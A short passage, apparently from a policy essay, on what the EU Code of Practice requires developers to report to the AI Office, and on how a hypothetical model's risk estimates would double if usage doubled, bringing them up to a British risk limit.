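The EU Code already requires some of this. Developers who sign it must give the AI Office their risk estimates, their assumptions about how people will use the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for release. For the hypothetical model, one such condition is growth in use. If use doubled to two billion conversations a year and nothing else changed, every point on the curve would double, and even the median estimate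 for the worst events would reach the British limit.
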